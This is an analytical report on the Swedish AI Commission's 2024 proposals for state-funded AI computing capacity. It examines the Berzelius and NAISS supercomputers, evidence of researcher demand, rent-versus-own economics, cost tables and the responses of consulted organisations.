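# The Svanberg AI Commission's proposals for Swedish AI computing capacity

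## Who wrote the roadmap, and what AI computing did Sweden have in 2024?

The Swedish government appointed the AI Commission in December 2023 to propose how the country should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). In its *Roadmap for Sweden*, the AI Commission (2024) asked the state for SEK 300 million for computers on which researchers could develop AI models and SEK 200 million for capacity to run finished models, plus SEK 25 million a year to keep each system up to date. It also wanted the state to pay at least half the cost of a Swedish "AI factory", an EU-supported centre that offers computing power, training and advice, especially to smaller companies.

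These requests are among the commission's 75 proposals, which range from electricity supply to public libraries. The commission estimated that all 75 would cost SEK 16.7 billion over ten years.

### The commission and its chair

The government took the formal decision on 7 December 2023 and gave the committee until 1 July 2025. AI-kommissionen (2025), the official Swedish edition of the roadmap (SOU 2025:12), includes the full text of the government's directive. The government asked the committee to analyse whether and how the state could contribute to AI infrastructure, such as clusters of computers for training AI services, computing resources and data storage. So the commission itself concluded that public money should be spent on computers; the government had not decided this in advance.

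The commission delivered its roadmap on 26 November 2024, seven months early. It said the matter was urgent because Sweden had dropped from 17th to 25th place in a year in the Global AI Index, a ranking of 83 countries by the British company Tortoise Media. By the time of delivery, the members had held five full-day meetings and 23 online ones, and had met more than 150 organisations and other interested parties. The roadmap lacked the impact assessment that Swedish rules require of such committees, so the commission supplied one in February 2025. The assessment explains how the commission calculated the cost of its five largest proposals. The requests for training computers, for capacity to run models and for an AI factory are not among the five, so the commission published less of the working behind their figures than it did for new graduate schools, for example.

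Carl-Henric Svanberg, the chair, came from industry. He had been chief executive of the lock maker Assa Abloy and the telecoms company Ericsson, and sat on the board of the lorry maker AB Volvo, as the Swedish Ministry of Finance noted in *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government*. He usually mentioned computing power as one of several basic conditions. In his foreword to the roadmap, he wrote that the state must ensure "available computing power", secure electricity, fast digital networks, skills and stable conditions for business. He had given much the same list in August 2024, when the commission visited Linköping University, where he once studied, and looked at its AI supercomputer. He told Linköping University (2024) that the commission was trying to understand what AI needs in order to flourish, and that "computing infrastructure" was one of the things that had to work.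 On the same visit, the university's vice-chancellor, Jan-Ingvar Jönsson, gave the commission seven priorities, the second of which was infrastructure "including powerful supercomputers".

On the day of publication, Svanberg wrote an article in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. Ericsson's *AI Commission delivers urgent roadmap to Swedish Government* (2024) quotes it at length. He called many of the measures "concrete, costed and possible for the Government to launch immediately". He also said the list was "not a smorgasbord", meaning that the government should not pick only the items it liked, because the proposals depended on one another. In February 2025 he joined a conference panel on AI, connectivity and computing with speakers from Ericsson and from CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power and had invested in a data centre in Falun. Business Sweden's *Leading the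 way in AI and Digitalisation* (2025) lists the speakers.

Several of the ten ordinary members worked for organisations that supply computing power or use a lot of it:

- Fredrik Heintz is a professor of computer science at Linköping University, according to Linköping University (2023). The university houses the Berzelius supercomputer and hosts NAISS, the National Academic Infrastructure for Supercomputing in Sweden.
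- Sara Mazur appears in the roadmap as "executive member", without her employer, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. The foundation paid for Berzelius.
- Martin Svensson is managing director of AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. On publication day the centre wrote that the proposals on computing power "point in the right direction", in AI Sweden's *The Swedish Government's AI Commission submits its final report* (2024).
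- Nicklas Berild Lundblad worked on public policy at Google's AI company DeepMind, as TechSverige's *Ketchup effect for AI?* (2023) mentions. Google also sells cloud computing.

The commission added seven "high-level experts" at its first meeting, in January 2024. They included the chief executives of Ericsson (Börje Ekholm) and AB Volvo (Martin Lundstedt), and Mats Granryd, who led the mobile operators' association GSMA and chaired the state power company Vattenfall. The heads of the Swedish Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency were also among the experts, according to the press release from the commission (AI-kommissionen). The roadmap proposes that these two agencies build a shared AI infrastructure for the public sector, and the agencies themselves estimated the cost.

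In its formal reply to the government's consultation on the roadmap, Ericsson described access to computing power as an indispensable part of Sweden's digital infrastructure. In October 2026 the company launched an AI supercomputer, Sferical One, with AstraZeneca, Saab, the bank SEB and Wallenberg Investments, according to Evertiq's *Svenska industrijättar lanserar Sferical One, en gemensam AI-superdator* (2026).

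### Chips, training and inference

Today's computers rely mainly on two kinds of processor. A CPU (central processing unit) is a general-purpose chip that does calculations one after another, very fast. A GPU (graphics processing unit) does many calculations at the same time on different pieces of data. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw pictures on a screen, but this ability also suits AI, which mostly involves simple arithmetic on very large tables of numbers. A supercomputer connects a large number of CPUs, GPUs or both through a fast network so that they can share one task. It is expensive to buy, uses a lot of electricity and needs heavy cooling.

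AI models use such machines in two different ways. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and its training can take months. Training jobs can wait in a queue, so the operator can keep the machine fully occupied day and night.

Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. These requests can't wait in a queue, because a chatbot that took several minutes over each reply would be of little use. The computer has to reply to many people at once within a fraction of a second, so its owner needs enough capacity for the busiest moments, even if part of it stands idle at night. This is why the commission asked for two separate sums. It expected inference to need more computing power than training in the future, and found that Sweden had no large shared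 system for it.

The usual measure of a supercomputer's speed is the petaflop, a million billion calculations per second on numbers with a decimal point. The figure depends heavily on the precision of those numbers. Scientific simulations normally need 64 binary digits per number, and so does the Linpack test, which determines the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest computers. AI models mostly manage with 16 digits or fewer, which a GPU can process much faster. DCD's *Linköping University's Berzelius supercomputer to receive $12.2m upgrade*, from 2024, rates Berzelius at 470 "AI petaflops" and at 5.25 petaflops on Linpack. These differ by a factor of about 90, so a comparison between two machines is meaningful only if both figures are of the same kind.

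### Renting or owning

An organisation that needs computing power can buy machines or rent from a cloud provider, in practice usually an American company. Renting is easy to start and suits anyone whose needs go up and down. The commission objected that renting costs considerably more per GPU-hour (one GPU working for one hour) than owning a machine and keeping it busy, and that organisations lose control over sensitive data when the data leave the country or a foreign company handles them. The commission added that owning machines builds expertise and guarantees some capacity in a crisis.

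The price argument for owning computing power depends on how heavily the machine is used. The English edition, largely machine-translated with "fairly minimal human post-editing", is slightly misleading on this point. It describes owning as cheaper "if the computing power is utilised", but the Swedish condition is *nyttjas fullt ut*, "fully utilised", which is much stricter. If a rented GPU-hour costs three times as much as an hour on an owned GPU that never stands idle, owning is cheaper only when the machine is busy more than a third of the time. The commission published no prices, so one cannot calculate the break-even point for Swedish users. Berzelius, at least, was well above any plausible break-even point in 2024, running at full load around the clock with queues of several days.

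The commission concluded that Sweden needed a mix of cloud services and nationally coordinated machines. In its press conference slides, it noted that large companies had both the expertise and the computers, while small and medium-sized ones needed to be able to buy computing power.

### NAISS and Berzelius

NAISS was the main public provider of computing for universities in late 2024. It worked at eleven universities and colleges, managed several of their supercomputers and handled researchers' applications for time on them. Most of this equipment served traditional scientific computing in fields such as physics, chemistry and climate research. Arrhenius, a general-purpose supercomputer that opened in Linköping in September 2026, is also primarily for such work. Swedish researchers could also use part of LUMI, a large GPU-based supercomputer in Finland. The Swedish Research Council had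 paid about 3.5 per cent of LUMI's cost, according to NAISS, and Swedish research gets a corresponding share of the machine.

Sweden's best-known AI computer, Berzelius, was outside this system. The commission described it as located "at" NAISS in both the Swedish and English texts, but *LiU Berzelius 2026*, NAISS's call for this year's applications, states that Berzelius "is not a NAISS system". The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private research funder, donated it directly to the National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) at Linköping University, and under the donation letter, projects funded by the foundation should have priority. Sweden's researchers had a strong AI computer in 2024, but the state had not bought it and did not set the terms of access.

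The foundation gave SEK 300 million for the original machine. About half of that covered the first installation, according to *Supercomputer Berzelius to be upgraded* by WASP, a large AI research programme that the foundation also finances. In June 2024 the foundation added SEK 125 million for an upgrade, bringing its donations to SEK 425 million. That is not far below the SEK 500 million in one-off spending that the commission wanted from the state for training and inference together.

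NSC has expanded Berzelius twice. Each of its main units, or nodes, is an Nvidia computer with eight GPUs. The table is based on the hardware list in NSC's *Berzelius*.

| Installed | Nodes | GPUs | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60 | 480 (Nvidia A100) | 40 GB |
| 2023 | 34 | 272 (Nvidia A100) | 80 GB |
| 2025 | 16 | 128 (Nvidia H200) | 141 GB |

When the commission published its roadmap, Berzelius had 752 GPUs of a type that Nvidia launched in 2020. The foundation had already paid for the third stage, but the university did not finish it until June 2025. Linköping University (2025) described the result as a doubling of capacity. The test results are in line with that, although the number of GPUs rose by only 17 per cent. The new part alone reached 6.42 petaflops on Linpack, according to TOP500's *Berzelius3*, against the 5.25 that DCD gave for the machine a year earlier.

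The most prominent Swedish product of Berzelius is GPT-SW3, a language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In January 2023, Reuters' *Sweden to upgrade Berzelius supercomputer with Nvidia AI systems* (2023) reported that the Swedish models from Berzelius had 20 billion parameters and that a 175-billion-parameter model, also fluent in Danish and Norwegian, was planned. Almost two years later, the commission said GPT-SW3 had 40 billion parameters and that the newest commercial models were considerably larger. WASP believed GPT-SW3 would have been impossible without Berzelius. In February 2026, the government announced a new Swedish-language model of its own. Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson argued that Sweden "needs high-quality AI in Swedish", as quoted in The Star's *Sweden to develop home-grown AI model in Swedish* (2026).

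Berzelius is still in service at the end of 2026, now with 880 GPUs, but fewer people can apply to use it. The rules in NAISS's *Berzelius Compute*, which predate the latest expansion, allowed any scientist in Swedish academia from PhD student upwards to apply. The current rules, in NSC's *Using Berzelius*, normally require a lead applicant who is at least an assistant professor and has a tie to the Wallenberg foundation, such as being the main holder of one of its grants or a faculty member in WASP. Group leaders at SciLifeLab, a national centre for life science, also qualify. Doctoral students and postdocs must apply through a supervisor or collaborator who meets these conditions. The project must aim at publication and may not process sensitive data. It must also either centre on AI or work out molecular structures from electron microscope data. Companies cannot apply in their own name,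 though the commission noted in 2024 that some got access through joint research.

A project can ask for at most 28,800 GPU-hours a month on the older part and 11,520 on the newer, equivalent to running about 40 and 16 GPUs around the clock. NSC and NAISS both still describe the newer part as in a pilot phase, but this is probably out of date, since NAISS is taking applications for it in the 2026 round.

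## Does a shortage of computing power hold back Swedish researchers and companies?

Researchers at Swedish universities ask for more than twice the computing time that the main national AI machine can provide. Some of that demand exists only because the time is free, but the shortage is real. There is much less evidence of a shortage for companies and public bodies, and a lack of skills or unclear law may hold them back more than a lack of computing power.

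According to the AI Commission, university researchers could train small models but not very large ones, and could not run models on a large scale. Large companies bought their own machines. Small and medium-sized companies managed with cloud services and local servers, though some with very heavy calculations might need a supercomputer. The Commission said public bodies mostly needed to run finished models around the clock, but security requirements and legal obstacles often made it hard for them to rent the capacity.

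### Full machines and free hours

The commission's evidence of a shortage for researchers came mainly from the Berzelius supercomputer, which was normally fully loaded and had queues of several days. NSC (2025) still marked the machine "Near full capacity" in an application guide from August 2025, two months after Linköping University finished its latest expansion, which added more GPUs.

A queue is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because a sensible operator wants some queue so that expensive GPUs don't stand idle each time a job ends. A three-day wait matters little to a team whose job then runs for three weeks, but much more to a doctoral student who wants to try twenty small variations one after another.

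The bigger problem with using queues to measure a shortage is that researchers pay nothing for time on the national systems, according to NAISS's *Annual report 2024* (2025). They may therefore ask for time even when it is worth less to them than it costs to provide. A queue for free GPUs can't show that another SEK 100 million of computers would produce more good research than SEK 100 million of salaries. NAISS's director, Erik Lindahl, seems aware of this trade-off. He wrote in NAISS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that government investment had to keep up with use, but that NAISS was careful not to ask for money from other research funding, because project grants pay the doctoral students.

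Applications are better evidence than queues because they show how much computing time researchers wanted and how much was available. NAISS publishes both figures for its own systems. The table covers two rounds in 2025, one for small projects and one with higher limits. NAISS reserves Alvis, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, for AI research. Dardel, at KTH in Stockholm, is a general-purpose supercomputer.

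| GPUs | Requested (GPU-hours a month) | Available | Requested ÷ available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvis, small projects | 269,980 | 130,000 | 2.1 |
| Alvis, larger projects | 976,710 | 400,000 | 2.4 |
| Dardel, AMD chips | 100,091 | 106,000 | 0.9 |
| Dardel, Nvidia Grace Hopper chips | 2,800 | 20,000 | 0.1 |

The Alvis figures may overstate the need somewhat, because they add up proposals from a whole year and researchers who expect cuts have a reason to ask for more than they need. But the figures also leave out some demand. In the larger round, no project could ask for more than 20,000 GPU-hours a month, which is about 27 GPUs running continuously, so anyone who needed 200 GPUs had no reason to apply.

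Requests for Dardel's AMD chips roughly matched supply, and most of the Grace Hopper time went unrequested. So researchers do not ask for everything that is free, which makes the excess demand on Alvis more believable. Part of the shortage is also specific to Nvidia chips. Much AI software uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and researchers must convert it before it runs on AMD chips. The Grace Hopper chips are made by Nvidia, but NAISS had only recently added them and gave priority to programs that did not work on Dardel's AMD chips, which probably reduced requests.

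LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer in which Sweden has a share, also uses AMD chips. *National Allocations Committee (NAC)* (Erhart, 2024), a presentation by the chair of the committee that allocates the biggest shares, puts Sweden's part at 450,000 GPU-hours a month, compared with 175,000 for large projects on Alvis. Yet LUMI received nine Swedish applications in 2023, while the national systems received 76. Sweden may still have used its full share, since a few large applications can fill a machine. But the figures suggest that help with converting programs would be a cheap way to get more out of machines that Sweden already pays for.

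The pressure dates back to at least 2022, and AI is only one of its causes. Erhart wrote of "heavy oversubscription" in the large rounds of 2022 and 2023. In 2025, researchers also asked for twice the available time on Tetralith, a Linköping machine made up mostly of ordinary processors. NAISS rejected some proposals that year and often cut the largest substantially.

All these figures predate Arrhenius, which has 1,528 GPUs and takes over projects from the older systems. Lindahl expected it to relieve only some of the pressure, because users quickly find new ways to use extra capacity. The commission had observed much the same and concluded that Sweden should aim for some oversupply. But if use always grows to fill the machines, a full machine doesn't prove that the country has too few. The government would need to know what the rejected projects would have achieved, and neither the commission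 nor NAISS has published that.

A project on Berzelius can use at most about 6 per cent of the machine's GPUs. That share is too small to train a model as large as those the leading companies sell, so the commission's claim about very large models does not depend on how long the queues are.

### When is owning cheaper than renting?

Queues are much better evidence for another of the commission's claims, that owning computers costs less than renting them. That is true only if the machine is busy for more than a certain share of the time:

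break-even share = cost per hour of an owned GPU at full use ÷ rental price per GPU-hour

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real buyer. Sferical One, the supercomputer that five companies launched in October 2026, has 1,152 GPUs and cost more than SEK 1 billion, according to Dagens PS's *Miljarddator i bruk* (2026). That is about SEK 870,000 per GPU, or SEK 20 an hour over five years (43,800 hours). If electricity, cooling, premises and staff add SEK 10 an hour, a GPU that never stands idle costs its owner SEK 30 an hour. If the owner replaces it after three years, the cost rises to about SEK 43.

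Rental prices vary with the chip and the length of the contract, so the table uses three assumed prices.

| Assumed rental price per GPU-hour | Break-even share, five-year life | Break-even share, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| SEK 40 | 75% | Renting is always cheaper |
| SEK 60 | 50% | 72% |
| SEK 90 | 33% | 48% |

Five years is a reasonable working life for a GPU, and Berzelius's first GPUs have been in service since 2021. But an old GPU does less work per hour than a new one. The owner bears that loss, while a customer who rents by the month can switch to a newer one.

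The commission used the same price argument to request computers for training and capacity for inference (running finished models), but the argument supports the first request much better. A training machine with a permanent queue is busy nearly all the time, so owning it makes sense for a university at most plausible prices. Inference needs spare capacity for busy periods, which weakens the case for ownership.

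### Could small companies share a machine?

A small company that needs 16 GPUs for seven weeks a year would use them only 13 per cent of the time if it bought them, far below any break-even share in the table. Four such companies sharing one 16-GPU machine would use it just over 50 per cent of the time, provided that they needed it in different weeks. But keeping a machine the size of Sferical One half busy would take about 270 such companies.

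The commission thought that small and medium-sized companies with heavy calculations would do best to buy computers or cloud services together, but that experience had shown this would take more companies than could be organised. The cost of computing could therefore keep some of these companies from using AI.

The difficulty is real, but cloud companies already solve it by buying the machine and selling hours on it to customers who don't have to coordinate with each other. A subsidy needs another justification. Perhaps the rental price stops projects that would benefit society as a whole, or some companies cannot let their data leave their control. The commission did not estimate how many Swedish SMEs are in either position. It pointed out that Canada had put 2 billion Canadian dollars into computing power with SMEs as an explicit target group, but this is not evidence of Swedish demand.

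Events have confirmed what the commission wrote about large companies. Sferical One has been running since late summer 2026. AstraZeneca wants to use it for developing medicines, Ericsson for AI models for telecoms networks, Saab for defence and SEB for financial services. Even companies of this size preferred to share the cost. Dagens PS describes the machine as a project of the Wallenberg sphere, the group of companies around the Wallenberg family's foundations and investment firms. The participants therefore already had close ties, an advantage that small companies lack.

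Sferical AI's owners have not announced any computing time for SMEs. *Sovereign AI compute for the next industrial chapter* (2026) offers the capacity to "partner companies", meaning the five founders and the bearing manufacturer SKF. The project also doesn't free up space for small companies elsewhere, since large firms already could not apply for time on Berzelius in their own name.

Commercial capacity is more promising for them, because anyone who can pay can rent it. CoreWeave and the Swedish company EcoDataCenter had invested SEK 8 billion in the data centre in Falun by the time of the roadmap, and EcoDataCenter planned another in Borlänge. In October 2026 the French cloud company Scaleway announced an AI supercomputer in Sweden, its first outside France, according to KSL's *Scaleway to build AMD-powered AI supercomputer in Sweden*. Scaleway may suit customers who worry about sending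 data outside the EU. The supercomputer will use AMD chips, so some customers will have to convert their software first, as researchers do on Dardel.

A data centre in Falun does not necessarily help companies there, because its owner can sell all its capacity to customers abroad. The commission wrote that Sweden must set requirements for such centres if they are to make the country more competitive. AI Sweden took a similar view in its consultation reply, *Remissvar för SOU 2022:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025). It welcomed private investment, both in capacity for sale on the open market and in shared machines, but argued that public money must complement it so that everyone benefits. It wanted national capacity to explicitly include SMEs and public bodies, with rules on open access and fair allocation. It also wanted the innovation agency Vinnova to share responsibility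 with the Swedish Research Council, so that academic needs would not decide everything. These conditions are sensible, but AI Sweden gave no figures on unmet demand, and its managing director had sat on the commission.

Chalmers complains in its *Yttrande angående betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* that SMEs would get dedicated money for computing directly, while universities would first have to identify their needs and then apply. On the evidence so far, Chalmers has a point, because universities are the group with documented excess demand.

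### Computers or skills?

The commission's chapter on computing cites no survey of what stops Swedish companies from using AI. Örebro University thought the roadmap had its priorities wrong. Its reply, *Remissvar över betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025), called knowledge and skills one of the main obstacles and counted only 13 of the 75 proposals as dealing with them.

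As an economic explanation, the university also argued that companies invest less in their employees' skills than would be best for society. The tax system probably makes this worse, because a company can reduce its tax by investing in machines or research, but normally not by training its staff. The university therefore wanted the state to give employers stronger incentives to train people. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it comes from an organisation that provides education. But the university did identify a market failure, which the commission does not clearly do in its account of SMEs and computing.

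Örebro universitet asked for concrete proposals to make computing power easier for researchers, companies and public bodies to access. For a small company with no supercomputing specialist, simpler access could be worth as much as a lower price. The Swedish Research Council (Vetenskapsrådet), which would receive much of the computing money, supported the proposed sums in its *Yttrande, AI-kommissionens färdplan för Sverige*, but wanted them to cover technical staff, user support and training too. Such staff are hard to find. When NAISS recruited AI specialists in 2025, some well-qualified foreign candidates turned it down because of the move or a better offer.

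### Public bodies and the law

In the public sector, the commission found that the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency ran AI on their own machines, while many small agencies, regions and municipalities had not started using it. According to the commission, these lacked both computing power and expertise, so a shared computer alone would not enable them to start. This is one reason the commission proposed an "AI Workshop" with common infrastructure and joint development.

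A small municipality could buy cloud services, but the commission warned that public bodies face legal obstacles when they do so, and can lose control of sensitive data even if the foreign provider's data centre is in Sweden. On this view, neither Falun nor Scaleway's new machine fully solves the problem.

Elsewhere in the roadmap, the commission reported that various organisations had told it that Sweden tends to apply EU rules on data and AI more rigidly than many other member states. If they are right, the government could remove some of the legal difficulty through clearer guidance, without buying any GPUs. Public bodies that handle patient records or defence secrets would still need machines under Swedish control, but the case for such machines is much weaker for a municipality that wants help summarising minutes of public meetings.

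Örebro universitet noted that the most recent statistics on AI use in the public sector were from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The government therefore had little basis for judging how many public bodies were waiting for computing power.

### If ready-made tools create most of the value

In its chapter on foreign AI resources, the commission divided the production of AI into five steps: basic research, chips and data centres, large models, tools built on those models, and the use of those tools in hospitals, factories and offices. It argued that most of the economic and social value arises in the last two. The first steps require enormous capital, and the United States and China dominate them, so Sweden's advantage probably lies in applying AI. Although the commission requested supercomputers, it wrote that a user applying AI needs a computer, knowledge, data and good ideas, but no supercomputer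 of its own. Martin Svensson, who signed the roadmap as a member, also told AI Sweden (2025) in June 2025 that Sweden's greatest potential is in applying AI.

One argument for state-funded supercomputers is that public money does not have to go where the most value arises. A company that profits from a ready-made tool will buy it without help. The state has better reason to fund things that markets supply too little of, such as basic research. This argument supports paying for university computers quite well, but gives little support for a general subsidy to companies.

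Companies may also need computing power in Sweden because their data are sensitive, and the five companies behind Sferical One have spent their own money on it. Jenny Nordlöw, who runs the operating company, told the news agency TT, in a report that Dagens PS published, that the owners can use the machine for very sensitive material because it is in Sweden and the data do not leave the country. The company also plans services based on Nvidia's open models, which the owners can adapt and run in environments that meet their own security requirements, Evertiq reported. Applying AI can therefore require a powerful computer in Sweden when the data must stay in the country, even if Sweden does not train the largest models from scratch.

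The commission also wanted some guaranteed capacity in a crisis, and had reason to worry about relying on foreign services. Google left out the EU when it launched its Gemini model in December 2023, and in July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its newest model for text, images and sound in Europe. A machine in Linköping would keep running if a foreign company withdrew its service, but it might stop when it needed new parts, because its chips are American too. The commission did not estimate how much capacity Sweden would need in such a situation, or which users would come first, so this argument can't be used to decide how large the investment should be.

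The commission's last reason was that people learn by building and running such machines. NAISS loses skilled staff to other employers and describes itself as a national incubator for technical expertise, which fits this argument. Cloud customers learn how to use AI but not how to cool, connect and schedule a thousand GPUs. The roadmap also gives no figure for how many people Sweden needs who can do the latter.

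## What national computing capacity did the commission propose, and what has the state funded?

The AI Commission wanted the state to pay for one computer system for researchers to train AI models and another for running finished models. The government's February 2026 action plan includes money for neither. The state has instead funded the AI factory, the existing research supercomputers and an "AI Workshop" for public bodies.

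### Why two systems?

The AI Commission wanted its proposed funding to go through the Swedish Research Council, which funds basic research: SEK 300 million for training, SEK 200 million for inference, and later SEK 25 million a year for each system.

Besides the need for immediate replies, memory is a reason to keep inference off the training machine. A model can answer quickly only if its parameters stay in the GPUs' memory between requests. GPT-SW3's 40 billion parameters take up 80 GB at 16 bits each. That would fill one of the GPUs that Berzelius gained in 2023, leaving no memory for users' questions. A model with 400 billion parameters would need at least ten of these GPUs. On a training machine, queued jobs couldn't use the GPUs holding the model even at night, when hardly anyone uses it.

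The training money would give researchers computing capacity to complement Berzelius. The commission wanted the inference system to serve companies and public bodies too, where cloud services do not suit them. That is a lot to expect from SEK 200 million, which would buy about 230 GPUs at Sferical One's cost of about SEK 870,000 each. Berzelius has 880 GPUs, although the new ones would be faster.

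It is also unclear what the state would be buying. The commission wrote that Sweden lacked a large inference system and should build one, but its formal proposal was to "upgrade and expand existing computing power". The Swedish text also uses the word *befintlig* ("existing"), so the discrepancy is not a translation error.

The Research Council (Vetenskapsrådet) called both sums reasonable in *AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025), but this is weak evidence that they were right, because it would have received the money. The research institute RISE, which helps to run the AI factory, preferred the Research Council's ordinary procedure for deciding what research infrastructure the country needs. In its *Remissvar avseende AI-kommissionens slutbetänkande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025), RISE argued that without coordination with EuroHPC, the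 EU's joint supercomputer programme, Sweden risked buying the same capacity twice and missing EU co-financing. RISE's solution would leave universities with the application procedure that Chalmers complained about, but the risk of duplication is real, since the AI factory also provides computing power for AI.

TechSverige, the trade association for Swedish technology companies, supported both grants. In its *Remissvar avseende betänkandet Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025), it also proposed letting small and medium-sized companies deduct 50 per cent of their AI spending from their tax, up to a ceiling. Each company could choose its own supplier, and the state would not have to estimate how many GPUs companies need. The disadvantage is that the state would also subsidise companies that would have paid the full price anyway.

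### What would it cost?

The commission published only a total for the computing chapter, so the breakdown below comes from the individual proposals. The AI factory's share is €30 million in the first year and €10 million in each of the next four, converted at the commission's exchange rate of SEK 11.49 per euro.

| SEK million | Year 1 | Years 2–5, per year | Years 6–10, per year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
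| Training | 300 | 25 | 25 | 525 |
| Inference | 200 | 25 | 25 | 425 |
| AI factory | 345 | 115 | 0 | 805 |
| Total | 845 | 165 | 50 | 1,755 |

The total for the first five years is SEK 1,505 million, or 13 per cent of the whole roadmap's cost of SEK 11,507 million over that period. Some press accounts put the roadmap at SEK 12.5 billion, which does not match the commission's table. Over ten years the share is 10.5 per cent. NAISS's *The AI Commission* (2024) gives the ten-year total as "around SEK 1.8 billion". More than half of the five-year total was for the AI factory, leaving SEK 700 million, or 6 per cent of the roadmap's five-year cost, for the two purely national systems.

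The commission proposed 44 times as much money for computing as for data, and the innovation agency Vinnova thought the commission had neglected data. In its reply, *AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), Vinnova pointed out that the data proposals came to only SEK 40 million, although leading AI systems depend on data as well as on computing power and model size.

### Is SEK 25 million a year enough?

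With the proposed annual grants, the state would need 12 years to save enough to replace the training system at its original price, and eight years for the inference system. If GPUs last five years, replacing both systems at their original prices would cost SEK 100 million a year, twice what the commission proposed.

Prices are falling, however, and spending on Berzelius gives a rough idea of how fast. The Wallenberg foundation's first SEK 300 million paid for the 2021 and 2023 stages, and its later SEK 125 million paid for the 2025 stage, which doubled the capacity. The same capacity therefore became up to 58 per cent cheaper in two to four years. Some of the SEK 300 million may have gone on things other than hardware, so the yearly fall was probably no more than about a quarter.

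The capacity that costs SEK 300 million today will cost SEK 71 million in five years if prices keep falling by a quarter a year, or SEK 133 million if they fall by 15 per cent a year. Five annual grants add up to SEK 125 million, more or less enough to replace the training system with an equally powerful one. But the commission wanted the grant to keep the system "competitive", and a machine with the same capacity would be five years behind by then.

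Running costs are a bigger problem. The commission described the annual sums as money for upgrades, development and staying competitive, and did not mention electricity or staff. At the Sferical One price, SEK 300 million buys about 345 GPUs. If electricity, cooling, premises and staff cost SEK 10 per GPU-hour, as in the earlier comparison of renting and owning, running them costs SEK 30 million a year. That is more than the whole annual grant, leaving nothing for new GPUs. The commission may have expected the Research Council or the universities to pay the running costs from other budgets, but it did not say so.

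Falling prices also weaken the case for the oversupply the commission wanted to some degree, on the grounds that the supply of computing power can itself affect demand and innovation. RISE agreed with the commission, and noted that Finland's investment in its AI factory was ten times as large as Sweden's. But if the state buys GPUs for SEK 100 million, nobody uses them in the first year and prices fall by a quarter a year, it could have bought them a year later for SEK 75 million. This risk is small for a training system, since researchers soon fill any new machine. An inference system for companies and municipalities could stand half empty for much longer, because nobody has measured how much they would use.

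The state could reduce this risk by buying in stages. The two national systems would cost SEK 950 million over ten years, and the commission wanted more than half of that in the first year. Spreading the money evenly would provide SEK 95 million a year, which would allow regular expansions like those of Berzelius. But the training system would then start small, and the commission's complaint was that researchers could not train very large models.

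### A yearly report, and the status of a railway

The commission wanted the Research Council, preferably together with its Nordic counterparts, to report each year on whether Sweden had enough computing power for AI. A good yearly estimate of demand would make it easier to decide when to expand, and the government should be ready to increase funding if there was a shortage. All four organisations supported this. RISE wanted the report to take account of what the other Nordic countries were investing, and the Research Council wanted to consult other research funders.

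The proposal's weakness is that the Research Council would judge its own need for more money. Figures on applications, rejected projects and idle machines would make its conclusions easier to check, but the commission did not specify what the report should contain.

The commission also wanted computing power for AI to have the same status as other critical infrastructure, "such as railways and electricity grids". Vinnova and TechSverige agreed, but TechSverige found it unclear what the proposal would mean in practice and how it related to other legislation. This is a serious gap, because the status could mean priority for electricity in a shortage, stricter security rules for operators or a long-term commitment to state funding. Each of these would cost money, and the state would not always be the one paying.

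RISE agreed only in part. It doubted that computing power for training was critical to society, but thought that data centres for running AI services were, especially when the services must not fail. The distinction makes sense because a research group can usually restart a training job from the last saved copy after a power cut, whereas a hospital that relies on an AI service may need it immediately.

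### The AI Workshop and the data centres

Two proposals outside the computing chapter also affect who gets computing power. The AI Workshop would give government agencies, regions and municipalities a shared, secure place to develop and run AI services, with access to cloud capacity beyond its own. A small municipality could choose ready-made services, such as transcription or translation, and get help from a team of experts. The commission estimated the cost at SEK 145 million in the first year and SEK 500 million in each of the following four, or SEK 2,145 million in total. That is more than the cost of all the computing chapter's proposals over the same five years, though it covers much besides computers.

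Vinnova supported the Workshop but expected it to take time, and did not want existing support for municipalities to lapse in the meantime. RISE wanted state-owned companies to have access too. Neither addressed the overlap with the proposed inference system, which would also serve public bodies.

The commission's other proposal was that the government start talks with companies planning large data centres and seek agreements that protect Sweden's interests. These centres use a great deal of electricity, and the commission thought that society benefits more from them if Swedish users can use their computing power. A past tax break gave it reason to seek something in return. Data centres paid a lower electricity tax until 2023, and the Swedish Agency for Growth Policy Analysis had concluded that this was not economically justified and mainly benefited large foreign operators.

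Five per cent of the SEK 8 billion data centre in Falun corresponds to SEK 400 million, nearly as much as the one-off sums the state would spend on training and inference capacity together. Swedish users would presumably still have to pay for the capacity, but they would have a guaranteed share. The commission did not explain what the state could offer companies in return, or what it could do if one refused.

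TechSverige did not oppose the talks, but thought existing laws on foreign investment and permits probably served the same purpose. It was more interested in a new start for data-centre policy as a whole, including electricity, land and faster permits.

### From 21st to the top ten

The commission proposed measuring progress with the Global AI Index. In the 2024 edition, Sweden ranked 21st for infrastructure with 26 points out of 100, while tenth place required 35. The commission wanted Sweden to be in the top ten by 2030.

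The infrastructure score depends mainly on computing power. The index measures this partly through the TOP500 list and partly through imports and exports of semiconductor materials. Download speeds, mobile subscriptions and internet access also count.

The TOP500 ranking is a poor test of the commission's own proposals because it does not rank machines by their speed on AI tasks, and a company's private supercomputer can raise Sweden's score as much as a public one. Sweden could therefore reach the top ten without giving researchers or small companies any extra GPU-hours. The commission warned that its indicators were a tool and not "an absolute truth".

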